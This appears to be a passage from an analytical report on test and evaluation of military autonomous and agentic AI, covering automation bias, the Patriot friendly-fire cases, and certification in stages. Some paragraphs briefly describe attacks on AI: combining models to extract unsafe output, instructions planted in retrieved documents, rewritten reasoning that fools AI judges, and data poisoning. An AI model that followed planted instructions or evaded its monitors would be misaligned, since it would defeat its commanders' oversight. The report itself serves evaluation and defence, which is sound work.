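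A system that asks a person to approve an action needs an equally clear rule for what to do when the person doesn't answer. If the boat treats no answer as a refusal, an attacker may get through when the supervisor is overloaded. If it treats no answer as consent, it can act without a person's approval, which moves it from in the loop to out of the loop even though nobody decided that it should.

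### How people rely on automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that it is wrong. It causes errors of commission, in which people follow the system's bad advice, as when a supervisor approves an attack on a ferry. It also causes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert, as when a supervisor overlooks an attacker that the boat didn't flag.

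Kahn and colleagues tested the first kind on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from a nine-country survey in 2022. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer after receiving advice that was attributed to an AI or a human analyst and was sometimes wrong.

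In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials with correct advice, so they understate how often bad advice misled people. Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates for trials with wrong advice at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for other differences.

By that estimate, cadets resisted bad advice about 92% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 96%. Using this as evidence for a 90% catch rate would be unsafe because the interval extends below 90% and the cadets had already made their own identification, which a supervisor watching a screen may not do. The experiment also counted people as misled only if they changed their answer, which excluded anyone who made the same mistake as the AI from the start.

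The cadets' training may explain their better results, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets scored 77% in practice rounds while the public scored 52%. Even after adjustment for practice scores, the two groups still differed in how often they followed bad advice. The experiment could not measure errors of omission.

Cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues classed about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's as rejections of correct AI advice. This measure probably overstates distrust, because it appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Still, training that makes people sceptical of bad advice may not make them more willing to accept good advice, so testers should measure both.

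What people hear about a system's tests also affects how they use it. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. This is sensible if the test results apply to the task, but if they don't, an impressive test record can make supervisors less likely to catch errors.

The effort needed to correct a mistake can also affect whether a supervisor corrects it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. People corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. The task was not military, but the result is a good reason to test the boat's real controls. A supervisor who can stop the boat with one button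 may catch errors that she would let pass if she had to open three menus.

### More automation and worse recovery

Older research suggests that the degree of automation matters too. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. More automation was correlated with better routine performance (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34). People who no longer do a task themselves can lose track of what is happening, so they have more to catch up on when they need to act.

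The trade-off was strongest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. For those experiments the correlation with recovery was −0.90, but only two of them measured recovery. The patrol boat would start choosing actions if the navy let it steer itself instead of recommending a course to the supervisor. Her catch rate when she chose every course would therefore be poor evidence of how well she would supervise a boat that chose its own.

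The meta-analysis gives reason for caution about human supervision, but it can't predict how many errors a supervisor will miss, because it ranked results instead of measuring the size of each effect. Most of the experiments tested students. The results also varied. Of the 11 experiments that measured participants' awareness of the situation, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it improved.

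Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory data. Earlier findings on driving are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some studies reported many more glances away from the road when the automation was on, and some found about the same workload as in manual driving. These disagreements strengthen the case for measuring the actual crew with the actual system, because general findings about over-reliance cannot establish that crew's catch rate.

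### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-known military failures of supervision happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army's Patriot system detects, classifies and shoots down aircraft and missiles under a crew's supervision. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Another Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

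Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of the 11 targets US Patriot units fired on in the campaign, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the cases, blamed automation bias but traced it to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. Neither the designers nor the testers paid much attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them.

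A series of operational tests had indicated that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. Engineers did not fully correct the problem, and operator training did not include the warning. Crews practised fixed drills in a culture of "trusting the system without question", and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. A supervisor who doesn't know how a system tends to fail is less likely to recognise a failure, so test teams need to pass their findings to the people who train crews as well as to engineers.

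The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not this campaign. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to endanger a friendly aircraft. A test with equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft would have given crews much more practice with enemy missiles than the war did and made the system's alarms look more reliable.

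The two shootdowns aren't enough to calculate a catch rate, which also requires the number of times the system misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire. Over-reliance also wasn't the only cause. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules, and that the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment, which should have identified it by radio, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the aircraft's crew thought the equipment was working. The board added that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other units. A more sceptical Patriot crew might have had doubts but been unable to resolve them in time.

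People can also die when operators wrongly distrust a system. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress.

### Small samples, training and better screens

Software can run thousands of test cases overnight, but Helmer and colleagues say that most programmes can get tens of human participants at best. Showing ten errors to each of three supervisors is not equivalent to showing one error to each of thirty, because the first test samples only three people. If one supervisor in ten is much worse than the rest, a sample of five has a 59% chance of including no poor supervisors.

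The zero-failure rule applies to people as well. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of supervisors meet a standard, the navy would need 29 randomly chosen supervisors who all met it. If meeting the standard means catching 29 errors out of 29, the team must stage 841 errors. A supervisor who catches 95% of errors would have only a 23% chance of passing. A navy with six boats may not have 29 supervisors to test. It could instead certify each person who will do the job, and allow the system its autonomy only when one of them is supervising.

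Volunteers and test crews may also be more capable or attentive than the people who later use the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2020) examined which individual differences affect people's aptitude for working with autonomous systems. Knowing these differences would help a test team choose a more varied sample. Simulators can provide more hours per person, but the test still needs a wider range of people.

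People often respond to evidence of poor supervision by saying that better training and interfaces can fix it, and there are good reasons to think these help. The Defense Science Board called for new Patriot software, displays and training to give operators more control, and Hawley quotes its advice to train crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that an organisation's training, procedures and policies influence how much its people over-rely on automation.

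An improvement still has to raise the share of staged errors that crews catch. If new training raises that share from 80% to 90%, testers need about 200 staged errors with the old training and 200 with the new to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few crews saying they feel more confident is much weaker evidence, because crews who rely too much on the system also feel confident.

The measured rate applies only to the training, screen and number of boats per supervisor used in the test. If the navy doubles the number of boats or shortens the training, it needs to measure the rate again. Until it does, it can keep the original staffing or restrict the boat to tasks for which its error rate is low enough without a supervisor's help.

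## Judging whether test results carry over to service

Every test result describes only how one version of the system did on certain measures, in certain conditions and at certain sampled points. Anyone who concludes from it that the system a unit receives will do well in service is making an inference that the test data alone don't support. Testers have to argue from other knowledge that the version, conditions, points and measures match what the unit will face.

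### How the match can fail

The unit may receive a different version of the system from the one that testers tried. Suppose the invented patrol boat's vision program runs too slowly on the boat's small processor, so engineers compress it by storing each of its numbers in 8 bits instead of 32. Accuracy on 10,000 test pictures falls only from 98.0% to 97.6%, but all 40 extra errors could be among the 200 pictures of distant kayaks. The program would then detect 140 of those kayaks instead of 180.

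The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model when it moves between platforms. The team can repeat the picture test on the boat's own processor for little more than the cost of computing time. Repeating sixty days of patrols would cost more, so the team must decide whether the old trial results still apply. The manual also notes that developers who train a program several times on the same data may get different models.

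Performance can also change between the sampled points. If the boat steers well in waves of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 metre, it might still steer badly at 0.8 metres, though testers will probably assume that it won't. Waves of that height in this harbour might arrive at a rhythm that makes the hull pitch, so that the camera keeps losing the horizon.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. The navy counts passes closer than 50 metres as failures, but the boat's wake might swamp a kayak at 60 metres, and the navy would record every such encounter as a success.

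### New conditions

Earlier trials show how often the boat fails in each condition they covered. Testers can reweight these results if only the mix of those conditions changes, but not if the boat meets a condition they never tried.

Suppose the navy moves the invented boat to a northern port where 5% of encounters take place among floating ice. The trials support a limit of 1 close pass in 1,000 encounters without ice. If s is the share of encounters in untested conditions and p is the limit for the tested ones, all that the trials can guarantee about the overall rate is:

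overall rate ≤ (1 − s) × p + s

With s at 5% and p at 0.1%, the bound is about 5.1%. Nobody expects the boat to fail every time it meets ice, but the trials don't support a lower figure. Engineers might get one by testing the radar against ice, or from a simulation checked in similar conditions, but the confidence would then come from that work. More summer trials would barely change the bound, because they reduce p but not s.

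### Opponents who adapt

Unlike bad weather, an enemy can deliberately exploit the conditions in which a boat performs worst. Suppose the 20 attackers in the invented identification trial used four tactics, with five vessels trying each. The software flagged all five that came straight in at speed, all five that drifted in with their engines off, four of the five disguised as fishing boats, and only one of the five that followed close behind a ferry. It therefore flagged 15 of the 20, which is the 75% recall in the test report. An enemy who discovers the weakness will follow a ferry every time, and recall will fall to about 20%. Five vessels are too few to measure that rate well, but 75% is clearly the wrong figure for planning.

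The zero-failure rule has the same problem because it assumes independent trials, while attackers repeat whatever works. A weakness that random trials would expose once in 1,000 attempts may cause failures in nearly every attack after the enemy finds it. The useful questions are how long an enemy would need to find a weakness and how quickly the navy could notice and fix it.

Under Manual 5000.101, tests of whether a system can survive attack must include four techniques against AI: data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. In an evasion attack, the enemy deceives the finished system, for example by disguising a boat. Interrogation means questioning the system to learn about it, and extraction means using AI techniques to retrieve specific information from data. Data poisoning, as the manual defines it, means tampering with the data that developers or testers use. A successful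 attack on test data could raise a system's score instead of lowering it.

### Interaction with other systems

A system may also behave differently alongside other systems. Suppose a navy's autonomous boat gives way by turning right, which worked in every trial with one boat. If the navy sends out two, both may turn into the same gap and block a ferry. With six boats there are 15 possible pairs, and the boats may also interact with the harbour's radar and traffic software.

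Combining AI models can also make them less safe. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which each of two models, attacked alone, complied with less than 3% of harmful requests. An attacker who used the two together got unsafe output 43% of the time. This shows that safety results for separate models can't simply be carried over to the combination. The 43% doesn't predict how often command software would fail, because the models were not a military system and the attacker had deliberately combined them.

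### Four kinds of dataset

For AI models, Manual 5000.101 tries to make the inference safer by controlling who sees which data. It divides the data into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Can developers see it? | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Yes | Testers may not use it to judge operational performance |
| Validation | Checks learning and helps developers tune settings | Yes | It comes from the same population as the training data |
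| Test | Measures the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes | Developers and testers share it, so that they judge the model consistently |
| Independent test | Measures how the model copes with operational conditions | No | It has no example in common with the other three |

Examples in the shared test set can come from the same population as the training data, so a good score may show only that the model handles similar examples. The independent set must represent operations, allow for faulty inputs, and mix familiar examples with new kinds. Testers should report results for familiar and new examples separately, because a combined score can hide poor performance on the new ones. If the invented boat's software is right about 97% of 800 familiar vessels and 65% of 200 new ones, its combined score is nearly 91%.

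The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a trusted agent to help build and maintain the test data, and the test organisations keep the independent set from the contractor. Even if the set stays secret, each reported score gives the contractor some information about it. Suppose a contractor submits 20 versions that are all 90% accurate, and the testers score each on the same 1,000 secret pictures. If the versions' errors are independent, chance alone will give the best one a score of nearly 92%. The contractor will naturally deliver that version, but its real accuracy will still be 90%. The manual suggests that the independent set should grow over time, which helps if testers score the final version on pictures they haven't used before.

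### Measuring the distance to the operating environment

Testers also need to know how closely their data match the conditions in which the system will work. The manual gives two examples of what to measure: how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether the combinations of features found in the operating environment also appear in the test data. It gives no formula or threshold for either. A dataset can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. For example, pictures of canoes on a mountain lake would differ greatly from the invented boat's training data but would not resemble the harbour any better.

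For the second measure, testers can list the features that matter and count their combinations. Suppose the navy records three things about each vessel: day or night, metal or plastic hull, and calm or choppy water. Taking two features at a time gives 12 combinations, all of which appear in the harbour's records. The test pictures include only 10 of them, with no plastic hulls at night or in choppy water, so 2 of the 12 combinations, or 17%, have no test evidence.

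A dataset can include every combination and still have the wrong proportions. In the invented identification trial, 80% of approaches were by day and 20% at night. If half the approaches in service are at night, the two mixes differ by 30 percentage points. The software wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless vessels by day and 6.3% at night, so its overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1.5% in the trial to about 3.3% in service. This difference in mix would not matter if the software performed equally well day and night. Testers therefore need to consider both the size of the difference and evidence about which features affect performance.

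These calculations cover only the features someone chose to record. If the software responds to the colour of the water and nobody recorded it, the results could fail to carry over even if the distance is zero on every recorded feature. The navy also needs good records of the harbour, and these may not exist for a port it expects to reach only in wartime.

### Why agentic systems make the inference harder

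Testers can at least describe the invented boat's inputs and keep its software the same for a while. Both are difficult with agentic AI systems. Richard and colleagues studied the assumptions behind existing test methods and whether they still hold for these systems. They screened 26 public documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document described what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists.

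From these practices they drew eight assumptions in four groups, and compared them with seven properties of agentic systems, such as memory that lasts from one session to the next. They concluded that agentic systems weaken all eight:

| Group | What tests assume | Why an agentic system weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each class | The system works out new sequences of actions |
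| Specifiability | Testers know what inputs the system will receive | It chooses its sources as it runs |
| Specifiability | The list of connected tools and systems is fixed | It can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new software version |
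| Stability | The goal stays the same | The system reorders its priorities as events change |
| Composability | Tests of the parts help predict the whole | Agents pass each other free text that nobody specified in advance |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it | Its behaviour is hard to follow, changes over time and leaves less time to step in |

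Specifiability is whether testers can describe a system well enough in advance to choose representative tests. Richard and colleagues give the example of software that recommends where to send military units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and, an hour before an attack, moving the unit that protects the main force. The first move is routine, but the second leaves the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A tester who sorts outputs by type would call both "reassign a unit" and might check only one.

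A system that chooses its own sources may also retrieve documents that contain instructions as well as information. An enemy can plant a sentence that the model treats as an order, and checking the document's format won't catch this.

A test result is stable if it still describes the system on the next run or in the next month. Small variations build up over a long task. If a second run has a 2% chance of diverging from the first at each step, the two runs have only a 55% chance of still matching after 30 steps. The system's goals can also shift. When it gives a task higher priority, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misunderstood its commander, and the output can look the same either way.

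The problem of composability is that evidence about a system's parts may not hold when engineers put the parts together. Testing only the complete system doesn't necessarily solve this, because its results may vary too much between runs. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

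### Two command-and-control scenarios

Richard and colleagues work through five imaginary scenarios. In one, an agentic system maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of warships. It combines reports from ships' radars, aircraft, submarines and allies, and decides which of them to query next, so it is responsible for both identifying gaps in the picture and filling them. If testers change the weather, the system may consult different sources. The testers then can't easily tell whether the weather or the choice of sources made the picture worse.

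A more serious problem appears when one watch officer relieves another. The system passes on its own inferences along with the sensor data, without marking which is which. For example, at 2 a.m. it might infer from a contact's slow speed that the contact is a fishing boat. By 6 a.m. the new officer sees a fishing boat on the screen, with nothing to show that this is only an inference. The software version hasn't changed, so nothing triggers a new test. Wiping the memory at each handover would return the system to the state in which it was tested, but it would also remove the continuity the navy wanted.

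In another scenario, a system that helps a headquarters plan a campaign gives supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate agents and combines their answers. Each answer may be sound by itself but assume a different timetable from the others. The supply agent might schedule the tankers for Thursday when the strike agent needs them on Wednesday. No test of a single agent can find that conflict, because it exists only in the combined plan. Human staffs used to catch such conflicts by talking to each other, but the software has replaced those conversations.

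Two headquarters could also give the planning system identical inputs and receive different plans, without either having made a mistake. Officers can judge each plan on its merits, but to judge the system, testers have to run it many times and measure how much the plans differ and how long each takes to produce.

### The claims that remain

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support a broad claim such as "the planning system is reliable", and they propose ten narrower claims instead. Four of these look most attainable, if the methods behind them mature.

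Testers can limit their conclusions to a declared mission, much as developers of self-driving cars declare the conditions in which a car will operate and test it in a sample of them. A headquarters could approve an AI planner for supply planning in one region, with a fixed list of sources. The approach is harder to apply in war because enemies change much more than roads do.

The claim can cover the steps a system took as well as its final answer. A planning system may produce a good plan after using the wrong tool or making an unauthorised request. People can't review thousands of long records, so some developers use another AI model to judge them. Richard and colleagues report that in one set of experiments, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised these judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They consider AI judges better suited to exploring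 and sorting results than to certifying a system.

A runtime monitor, like those on test ranges, can block actions that break a rule, but only if engineers can state the rule exactly. They can do this for "send no order without an officer's approval" but not for "respect the commander's intent".

Finally, testers can measure how much results vary between runs and claim that the variation stays within a stated range. They need to start each run with the same software, tools and memory. Suppose a planner's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, and its developer says that an update raised its score by 3 points. Testers would need about 44 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, so one good run after the update would be almost no evidence that the planner had improved.

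The other six claims are further from practical use. Two concern changes in service. One is about whether testers can trace a shift in behaviour to its cause, and the other is about whether a correction reaches every copy of a false belief in time. Testers can investigate the cause by altering one item in a system's memory and rerunning the same task. But they also need to know where each item came from, which developers seldom record. The remaining four claims concern groups of agents. For these, testers can plant a known error in one agent's output and see whether the others catch it or pass it on.

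### How strong the study is

Richard and colleagues reasoned from descriptions of test methods and agentic systems, without running an experiment, so they can show that an assumption is doubtful but not how often it will fail in a real headquarters. Their case is strongest where it needs no measurement. For example, if a system is retested only when it gets a new version number, and memory changes its behaviour without one, then the change will not trigger a retest. Measurement would be needed to find out whether that change is large enough to matter.

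Classified programmes may already have better methods, and public documents contain little about the informal skills of experienced testers. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the proposed remedies come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The study identifies supervisability as a problem but does not assess how to solve it. Agentic systems that keep a person in charge of decisions depend on evidence about supervision, which requires experiments with people. Testers also need to measure how well a system performs before they can judge whether an operator relies on it too much.

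### Agent Network

These problems arise in Agent Network, a US programme whose AI agents search intelligence systems for commanders. It is meant to present options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department's AI office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The programme builds on earlier work by Palantir, whose software already supports US targeting, and on technology from a smaller company, Lumbra.

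The department promised rigorous testing during both development and fielding. It also said that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. The announcement gave no test plan, measures, pass criteria or dates. Searches up to early December 2026 found no published test results, though classified or other unpublished results may exist. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the department has kept its promise.

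Officials inside the department should know more. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that the leaders of Agent Network and six other priority projects must demonstrate progress to senior officials every month, with the first demonstrations due in July 2026. A demonstration can show that a system works at least once, in conditions its developers probably chose, but not how often it fails.

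Useful evidence would have to address each step of the inference from test results to service. The network may change whenever someone adds an agent or a data source, so a test report would need to identify the version tested. Three regional commands face different enemies and use different sources, so a trial in the Pacific is weak evidence of how the network would perform in Europe. Speed is the easiest thing to measure, but options that arrive within seconds may be wrong or omit the best one. A commander who chooses among three options makes the decision, but only after the software has excluded all the others.

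Keeping track of the agents may be hard. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence intelligence security official who described enthusiasm for letting people across the department build their own agents. The official, who does not work directly on Agent Network, acknowledged that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and thought governing them all would be nearly impossible. This is one person's view, but it concerns the most basic requirement, knowing which agents are in service.

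The announcement also did not mention whether the Pentagon's independent test office would oversee the programme. According to the GAO, that office had 45 authorised civilian posts by January 2026, up from a low of 30. But it oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 the year before. Its manual for AI systems excludes generative AI, which Agent Network probably uses, since the department credits "frontier AI companies" with part of the work.

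### People, older weapons and the cost of delay

Commanders have always relied on people and weapons without complete evidence. An army gives a new lieutenant a platoon based on courses, a few exercises and her superiors' judgement, without first putting her through 2,995 practice ambushes. She will certainly meet situations that her training did not cover. If that is acceptable, it seems unfair to demand near-certainty from software.

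The comparison between testing people and testing AI systems is partly fair, but evidence about people carries over for reasons that don't apply to a new AI system. Armies have centuries of experience of how people fail when they are tired, frightened or confused. A lieutenant who can read a map in one valley can usually read one in the next, and she can often tell when she can't handle a situation and ask for help. Testers have to establish how a new AI system fails, whether its skills carry over to new settings, and whether it can recognize its limits and ask for help.

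People also tend to make different mistakes from each other, while copies of a program share the same faults. Suppose 1 helmsman in 100 would misread a certain buoy. A fleet of 100 boats would then have about one such helmsman. If the boats instead all run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that it misreads the buoy, the average number of errors is the same, but there is a 99% chance that no boat gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all 100 do. Shared software is easier to gather evidence about, because every boat's experience adds to the record of the same program, whereas each helmsman has to be assessed separately.

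Limited testing has been enough for some older weapons but not for others. A modest number of firings can be enough for a shell, because engineers understand the physics and can calculate where it will land at an untested range. The armed forces have also fielded conventional weapons on thin evidence, but that doesn't show it was wise, since the results were sometimes bad enough to change the law. Congress created the independent test office in 1983, after a 91–5 Senate vote (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Scandals including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's test failures had exposed weaknesses in operational testing.

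Delay is the more serious objection, because troops may be in danger while testers work. Hegseth, who has argued that moving too slowly is the greater risk, said in January 2026 that barriers including test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also ordered measures of how fast the priority projects deploy AI. *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, an opinion article in Inkstick, criticizes the strategy for judging success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. Counting deployments is a poor way to measure how well troops are protected, because an unreliable system adds as much to the count as a reliable one.

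Weighing delay against error requires estimating the risk of each. Suppose the invented harbour has a 1% chance each month of an attack that only a boat free to fire by itself could stop. Over two months, that risk is about 2%, and the boat would meet about 2,400 vessels at 40 a day. If firing on a harmless vessel is as bad as letting an attack through, fielding the boat now is better only if it would wrongly fire in fewer than about 1 in 120,000 approaches. The danger of delay is not evidence that the boat meets that limit, and two months of live trials couldn't establish it either.

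The navy could also put the boat on patrol with a supervisor who approves each shot. If this arrangement could stop four out of five of those attacks, the risk from not letting the boat fire on its own would be 0.4% over the two months instead of 2%. The break-even error rate would then fall to about 1 in 600,000, even before counting the supervisor's own mistakes. The urgency is therefore a much stronger reason to put the boat on patrol quickly than to let it fire without approval.

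## Granting autonomy in steps and withdrawing it

For the navy in the invented example to put its boat on patrol early while keeping control of the gun, officials have to approve the boat's tasks separately. They also need a way to withdraw a permission, because the evidence for it can go out of date.

### Approving one task at a time

In task-based certification, officials approve each task separately. The Department of Defense compares this to how people qualify for a job, starting with limited duties and taking on others as their training progresses. The test team breaks the mission into tasks, and the harder tasks into subtasks. It tests each one in realistic scenarios, including threats and unexpected events, and measures accuracy, speed and safety. Officials certify the tasks the system performed well enough and withhold certification for the rest. Developers then improve the system,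 testers run new scenarios, and officials may widen the approval.

Testers have traditionally checked requirements one by one. The hypothetical boat could meet separate requirements for radar range, turning circle and radio delay and still be unable to get past a ferry. Task-based certification depends on whether the boat can get past the ferry.

The department acknowledges that good scenarios take time and money to develop, and that judging complex decisions is partly subjective. Separate certificates can also miss problems that arise when a system does two tasks at once. For example, the boat might dazzle its own night camera when it shines its lights to warn a vessel, and so fail to see a kayak. The boat's four functions make six pairs, and testers should try those that will occur in service.

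Tasks may share software too. If the same vision program supports both warnings and navigation, retraining it to give better warnings could make the boat steer worse. Each certificate should list the components it depends on, so that officials know which approvals a change affects.

### Licensing a machine like a driver

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposed a similar scheme for the Air Force Research Laboratory. It compares approval with a driver's licence, which lets a person drive certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes. The licensing authority may consider a road test, a driving course, the applicant's age and any previous licence, but it doesn't need proof that the driver will never crash. An autonomous system would likewise receive a licence that specifies its missions, environments and way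 of operating. The licence would often cover the machine and its human partners as a team.

Their main example is an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft that plans its own route. High winds push it off course and make its speed estimates less accurate, so it may hit trees, buildings or power lines. Officials might license it first for light winds over flat ground, then for stronger winds or obstacles but not both, and finally for general use. They could field it as soon as the licence covered enough conditions to be useful, and use its flight records as evidence for a wider licence.

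Fair-weather flights, however, are weak evidence of how a system will perform in storms, and the comparison with drivers is less useful here. People who practise on dry roads may also become better at driving in the wet, but Fortune (2015) reported an argument that driverless cars don't improve in this way and need a software upgrade to cope with rougher conditions. Machine learning could change that, but a car that learns on the road may no longer behave as it did when the examiner tested it.

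A driving test can be short because, as London and Danks (2018) point out in *Regulating autonomous vehicles*, it relies on the assumption that a human who knows the rules and can complete a simple course can also cope with real roads. The examiner doesn't check whether the applicant can recognise a child in a Halloween costume, but somebody has to check this for software.

Military pilots also qualify partly on trust. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, explains that a US naval commander who qualifies a pilot is trusting that pilot's judgement in abnormal situations. The thesis also analyses flight tests of an autonomous system on a task reserved for qualified pilots. The system completed the task in controlled conditions but not in unanticipated ones, where a pilot would have used judgement. This is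 only one system and one task, but it shows why a machine needs a harder test than a pilot does.

The threat of losing a licence gives drivers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't influence software, so it has to influence the software's developer and the unit that uses it. A fault in one boat may also be a reason to suspend every boat with the same software.

Licensing may still help win public acceptance. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. But a familiar exam could also lead a crew to trust a machine more than the evidence justifies.

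### Recording what the system would have done

Porter and colleagues instead compare the process to training doctors. Residents start with lower-risk procedures under close supervision, while senior doctors ask them what they would do in riskier ones. As residents show competence, they work with less supervision and take on harder cases.

The same approach could work for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. In one example, an autonomous fighter enters service for reconnaissance only. During flights, its software records when it would have used electronic attack but does not carry it out. Evaluators study these "shadow" decisions before they let the fighter attack equipment electronically, at first with a person approving each attack. The fighter must enter service with completed software for the later tasks and recorders to capture its decisions.

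The hypothetical boat could patrol with its gun locked and record every vessel it would have fired on. Recording the 300,000 approaches needed to support the claim that it stays within the navy's limit on wrongful attacks would take one boat 20 years, or six boats about three and a half. The boats' software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

Nearly all these vessels would be harmless, though, so the records could show how often the boats would fire on a ferry but would contain very little evidence of how often they would miss an attacker. The records also couldn't show how another vessel would have reacted, because the boats took no action. The navy would still need staged attacks to test both.

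### Human performance as a threshold

Officials have to decide how well a system must perform each task. They could, for example, require it to match or beat a trained person. The Department of Defense recommends using existing proficiency standards as a baseline, but warns that a suitable standard may not exist and that experts must interpret those that are harder to measure. Its 2025 guidebook describes tools for this work as still in development.

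Requiring a system only to match the average operator can be too lax. Suppose that 90 of the navy's 100 helmsmen pass too close to another vessel once in 1,000 encounters, and the other ten do so 11 times in 1,000. The average is 2 in 1,000, so an autonomous boat could meet the standard while making the error twice as often as a typical helmsman. The navy would probably retrain the ten helmsmen who raise the average. Most people may also do a task poorly. In the Air Force's planning experiment, only 48% of people's plans were viable, so a program would have done better even if half its plans had failed.

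Requiring a machine to match a person can be too strict in other cases. Suppose a person clearing a minefield finds 95% of the mines and a machine finds 90%. The rule would keep the machine off the minefield, but if the machine went first, the people who followed would face only a tenth as many mines.

A system should be compared with what it will replace. If the boat takes over from a two-person crew who check each other's decisions, it should be compared with that crew, not with one helmsman. If nobody patrols the harbour at night, it should be compared with having no patrol.

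### When waiting for a human costs too much

Officials can also compare the expected results of different kinds of supervision. The following rule is an illustration and appears in no directive. Acting alone is preferable when its expected harm is below the expected harm under supervision plus the cost of waiting for a human:

e₁ × H < e₂ × H + W

Here e₁ is the error rate when the system acts alone, e₂ is the error rate under supervision, H is the harm from an error, and W is the average harm from waiting, per action. If the error rates are 1% and 0.1% and an error causes 100 units of harm, the expected harm from errors is 1 unit per action when the system acts alone and 0.1 units under supervision. Acting alone is therefore justified only if waiting causes an average of more than 0.9 units of harm per action. If delay matters in only one action out of 50, it must cause more than 45 units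 of harm each time it does.

If a system completes 299 trials without an error and a sponsor enters an error rate of zero in this calculation, acting alone will seem better even if waiting would do very little harm. A cautious official would enter 1%, the upper limit that those trials support.

The same scores can justify different grants in different places. Suppose the boat wants to leave its route to inspect a vessel. It chooses a bad course 1% of the time alone and 0.1% of the time if the supervisor must approve the course, and waiting for her costs 0.5 units because the vessel may get away:

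| Place | Harm from a bad course | Harm the supervisor prevents, per action | Cost of waiting | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 10 units (lost time and fuel) | 0.09 units | 0.5 units | The boat acts alone |
| Near civilian traffic | 1,000 units (a possible collision) | 9 units | 0.5 units | The supervisor approves each course |

This assumes that the error rates are the same in both places, which the navy would have to test.

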